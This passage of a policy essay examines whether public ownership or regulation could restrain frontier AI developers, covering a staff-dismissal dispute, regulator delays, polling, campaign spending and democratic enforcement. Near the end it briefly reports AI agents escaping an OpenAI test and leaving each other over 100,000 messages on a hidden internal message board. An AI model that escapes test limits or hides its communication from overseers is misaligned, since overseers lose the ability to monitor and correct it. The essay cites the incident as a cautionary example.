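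### What outsiders can learn

Inspectors can't examine a model they don't know exists. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the incidents that the AI Office is now looking into. Otherwise, outsiders depend heavily on what employees can tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that can be.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

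The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. By Korbak's account, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside testing organisation, even though dealing with METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

People outside the company cannot tell which account is true without seeing the evidence, much of which may be confidential. A company does need to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning staff. But either way, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to say less, and the evaluators may never find out what information they missed.

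Public ownership would only partly solve this problem. Directors representing the public could demand the company's records without opening an investigation, but they would still need someone to tell them which records to ask for. In a government laboratory, telling an evaluator which records to ask for might be a crime if it involved disclosing classified information.

The law could name inspectors employees may speak to freely, and forbid companies to punish employees who do. The AI Office already has a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, but they can use it only to report possible violations of the AI Act. If the research exemption covers internal models, an engineer worried about one might have no violation to report.

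### How quickly regulators can act

The AI Office sent its formal requests about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had not opened a formal investigation by early December. Before gaining its enforcement powers, the EU had also spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In the earlier illustration of an intelligence explosion, the leader's advantage more than doubled in six months.

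*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that rules often take effect only after developers have made the important design choices, when the consequences are hard to undo. The US government's order against Fable took effect the same day, but officials did not have to explain their reasons.

A public owner with a majority on the board could stop a training run quickly by voting not to fund it at the next meeting. Regulators could match this if developers needed permission before starting a large run or using a much more capable model internally, because developers would have to wait until inspectors finished their work. This would require enough expert inspectors to avoid delaying harmless projects for months, and a court that could overrule them quickly.

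### Who influences the regulator

AI companies have strong reasons to influence the people who regulate them. Trump planned to sign a broader version of his June order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the original proposal (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The calls may not have changed his mind, since he had long preferred light regulation, but they show how easily the callers could reach him.

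Foreign regulators also face pressure. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. European officials may consider that threat when deciding whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic.

Unlike a public shareholder, a regulator does not lose money when a safety rule lowers share prices. A president would also gain less power by capturing a regulator than by capturing the Sanders commission, which would vote the public's shares as well.

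## Whether public control could come in time and last

Public control would be of little use if it arrived after one developer had pulled far ahead, or if a later government could easily abolish it. American voters support public ownership of AI companies much more than Congress does, and even a willing Congress would need many months to put a public owner in charge.

### What voters want and what Congress is considering

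Between 18 and 29 June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they supported proposed legislation that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random subset of respondents saw a version that named Senator Sanders. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% supported the plan without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%.

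The overall gap could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only part of the sample. The wording probably also helped, since "a fund owned by the American public" sounds more attractive than a commission whose members the president appoints. Support for regulation was even higher, with 81% wanting the government to be able to block risky AI systems and 89% wanting independent reviews of the most powerful ones.

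These opinions may not change many votes. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Yet 64% of respondents to an October poll thought AI was moving too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, by the journalists Ortutay and Sanders (2026).

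Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. By August, BillTrack50 (2026) showed one sponsor and no further action. The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects for AI legislation generally. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 261 of the 435 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

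Senate rules let a simple majority pass some tax and spending measures, so the transfer of shares might pass that way. But the same rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so the commission could lose its power to put directors on company boards, leaving the public with income from the shares but without control. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

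Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support government stakes in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), though the stakes President Trump has discussed would be voluntary.

Democrats have not united behind public ownership either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that progressives mostly favour moratoriums, worker protections and taxes, while business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions of these policies. It quotes one party insider as saying, "There is no plan."

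The three main AI safety bills before Congress in early December would all regulate developers without buying them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act the toughest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, so they could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Unlike Sanders's bill, the draft has a Republican backer.

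### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors can spend heavily against politicians who threaten them. Sanders said in June that this made his conversations with AI executives harder, according to Roll Call. The 2026 election showed that such spending can fail.

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes much AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. The committee spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive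 federal regulation" of AI companies.

Groups that favour safety rules spent heavily too. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave $3 million in October to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who has long championed AI safety.

This was only partly a victory of voters over owners, because Anthropic backs Public First, and employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI gave money to the safety side. Many of these donors would probably unite against a serious attempt to take half of every AI company.

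### A calendar for the Sanders bill

Under the U.S. Senate text, the tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and the president would have to nominate each commissioner within 30 days of receiving the relevant list from congressional leaders. The text sets no deadline for the leaders to provide the lists or for the Senate to vote on the nominees.

The calendar below assumes the commissioners take office four to ten months after the president signs the bill. On the fast schedule, shareholders hold a special meeting to elect directors two months later. On the slow schedule, the commission waits for the next annual meeting, 18 months after the signing.

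| Step | Signed on 1 July 2027 | Signed on 1 July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund receives its shares | Late September 2027 | Late September 2029 |
| Commissioners take office | November 2027 to May 2028 | November 2029 to May 2030 |
| Commission first votes for directors | January 2028 to January 2029 | January 2030 to January 2031 |

The first column needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override him. The second waits for his successor, who takes office in January 2029.

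Suppose an intelligence explosion begins in January 2027. If it lasts one year, it ends just as the first public directors arrive under the fastest schedule, and one to three years before they arrive under the others. If it lasts ten years, the directors would have six years to act even under the slowest schedule.

Nobody knows which is more likely, or when an explosion would start. In November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Irwin and colleagues note that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most informative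 evidence from the public version of its report. An explosion could therefore be well under way before Congress had the evidence to act.

Lawsuits could add further delay, though perhaps less than expected. An 1867 law generally stops people from suing to block a federal tax before they have paid it. If the courts accepted that the transfer was a tax, companies would have to hand over the shares before they could challenge it in court. But a judge could suspend the whole plan if the courts decided it was a seizure of property.

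### Faster ways to act

Congress can move much more quickly in a crisis. On 3 October 2008 it authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and within four weeks the Treasury had bought $115 billion of shares in eight large banks. The Treasury could act this quickly because it used existing officials and took shares with almost no voting rights. A commission independent of the president takes longer to create. Sanders could shorten the wait by adding deadlines for the lists and the Senate's votes. His proposal could also ban larger training runs until the commission was ready.

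Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect, the same time as the slow schedule for electing public directors. But the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. In California, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to cap self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on this from January.

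Local governments already have some control over compute, because data centres need land, electricity and permits. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, calls these "points of democratic leverage" and proposes withholding permits from the largest training facilities until developers meet safety standards. In November's ballot measures, 40 of 41 jurisdictions voted against unrestricted data centre development. Refusing a permit doesn't affect data centres already running, and a developer can build elsewhere, but a town council can do it next month without waiting for Congress to create a new institution.

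### Taking over capital before superintelligence arrives

A much more radical argument for acting early concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. On this view, the state should take control of all long-term capital just before ASI arrives, then hand that control to the ASI under a constitution that requires an equal distribution of wealth. Otherwise, people who happened to earn or inherit fortunes shortly beforehand could permanently own most of the economy and control politics too. If the state waited, the plan would probably fail, because the ASI's owners could then prevent any redistribution.

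Supporters of this plan argue that even if socialism makes an economy less productive, as its critics usually object, the loss would hardly matter after ASI. If markets run by ASI would make the world a million times richer, a state system only 1% as efficient would still make it 10,000 times richer than today. People's incentives to work would also matter less if AI did nearly all the work.

That point is reasonable if ASI has already arrived and nobody threatens the country using it, but it doesn't apply during the intelligence explosion. A state that cut its own efficiency by 99% while a rival kept going could lose the race, and the rival would then decide how to distribute the wealth.

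The more serious objection is political. Critics call the plan enlightened despotism because nobody could challenge or dismiss the AI in charge. They also object that it treats fairness as a problem a sufficiently intelligent system could solve, even though people disagree about what is fair. Supporters reply that doing nothing might be just as authoritarian if a few owners became so rich that ordinary people could not afford to live on Earth. That is a strong complaint about private ownership, but it does not make an unaccountable AI democratic. The argument's more useful point is that owners have to give up control while they still need other people's cooperation.

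### How a later government could undo public ownership

Public ownership is easy to reverse. Britain nationalised its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953, nationalised most of it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988. Voters could change their minds because neither the state nor the private owners were powerful enough to stop the next transfer. If a government sold its shares in the leading AI developer during an intelligence explosion, the buyers might become too powerful for any later government to take the company back.

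A president could also keep the shares and change who controls them. The Sanders bill would protect commissioners from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since given presidents much more freedom to remove the heads of independent agencies. Commissioners would be less likely to defy the president if they expected to lose their jobs for it.

The fund might also survive but shift from restraining the industry to promoting it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in their essay on Schneier on Security, expect that the managers of a fund holding Nvidia's shares would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. Citizens who depended on the fund's payments might then vote against slowing the industry.

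### Whether democracies can restrain owners at all

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that democratic states already fail to restrain owners and were built this way. Veitch quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that despite universal suffrage "American voters were powerless against owners", because the Constitution protected private property so strongly. Elections are compatible with enormous inequality, and companies lawfully avoid taxes that voters might want them to pay. Veitch thinks the law could not restrain economic power without giving up the rules about property and rights that a capitalist economy depends on.

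Veitch thinks AI would make matters worse because the law works by threatening people with punishment, and software can't be imprisoned and doesn't fear prison. This would weaken dictatorships too, because they couldn't frighten an autonomous AI into obedience or count on its loyalty.

The best answer is that democracies have restrained owners quite severely without abolishing private property. In 1935 Congress gave most private-sector workers the right to form unions and bargain with their employers, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1937. By 1944 the top rate of federal income tax was 94%. In the point about software, Veitch also overlooks the people who run it. Although a judge cannot jail a model, the judge can order its operator to turn off the computers and jail an operator who refuses.

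This answer depends on workers' power to stop production, which automation could remove. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied General Motors factories for 44 days. They stopped much of the company's production until it recognised their union, whereas factories run by robots would have kept producing cars.

### Why elites accept democratic rights

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a theory of why this kind of pressure matters. They ask why rich elites ever let poorer people vote, knowing those voters might tax them.

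In their model, ordinary citizens greatly outnumber the elite but can only occasionally organise well enough to threaten a revolution, for example during an economic crisis. The elite can respond with force, or it can promise to share its wealth. But everyone knows it could break that promise once the threat has passed. Giving people the vote is more convincing, because they can keep choosing the government afterwards. The elite accepts this when repression would leave it worse off.

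The right to vote can therefore outlast the protest that won it, but an elite may still overthrow a democracy if it expects to gain more than it would lose from a coup. Rights last as long as people can impose heavy losses on those who try to take them away.

Suppose a public fund pays citizens $350 billion a year. At an interest rate of 5%, cancelling those payments forever would be worth $7 trillion to whoever kept the money. If strikes and disobedience after a coup stopped a quarter of the American economy for a year, they would destroy about $8 trillion of output. An elite that bore this loss would do better to leave the payments alone. But if machines did the work and the policing, resistance might cost the elite almost nothing, and stealing the payments would be worth even more because AI companies would have grown.

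The theory does not explain every democracy. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the push for democracy often came from newly rich groups who wanted to protect their property from the state. On their account, rights could survive automation if several rich groups still feared one another. But those groups would have much less reason to protect everyone else's rights than their own.

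### What would enforce a share or a vote

A citizen's share in a public fund is an entry in a register. If the payments stop, the citizen can sue, and a judge can order the government to pay. Officials then have to obey, or other officials have to make them. At each step, a person has to decide to follow the law. If AI systems did all these jobs, whether the citizen got paid would depend on whose instructions the systems followed.

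Courts have little power to enforce their own rulings. After Alabama adopted a constitution designed to stop Black people from voting, Jackson Giles sued on behalf of more than 5,000 Black residents of one county. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to help, partly because it doubted that it could enforce an order against the state's white population. Alabama's landowners relied on Black workers at the time, so being economically necessary isn't enough to protect people's rights either. In 1957, a court order to desegregate a school in Little Rock succeeded because President Eisenhower sent soldiers to enforce it and they obeyed him. Once machines enforce the law, courts will be able to protect citizens only if those machines follow judges' orders over those of presidents and owners.

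Dividing control of compute and armed force is more promising, because it does not rely on millions of people being able to strike. If separate bodies controlled the data centres, the model weights and the army, each could stop the others from seizing power. But they could also make a deal at everyone else's expense. For centuries, the nobles of Venice prevented any one man from becoming a dictator, but ordinary Venetians had no vote. To protect citizens, elected bodies would have to hold some of these powers, and the machines would have to be designed so that control passes to the winners of each election.

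AI systems designed to uphold constitutional limits could replace the soldier who refuses an illegal order. This is the only protection that could work without any human cooperation during a coup, but people would first have to build the systems properly and prevent anyone from secretly retraining them. Developers cannot yet do this reliably. Common Dreams reported that AI agents escaping from an OpenAI test left one another more than 100,000 messages on a hidden message board inside the company's systems. AI systems that ignore the limits of a test might also ignore constitutional limits.

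Even a reliable system would need a lawful way to change its rules, since a constitution that nobody could amend would keep its original mistakes. Whoever controlled the amendments would have great power, so several independently elected bodies should have to approve them. Citizens have the best chance of getting this arrangement while armies still need soldiers and companies still need workers.
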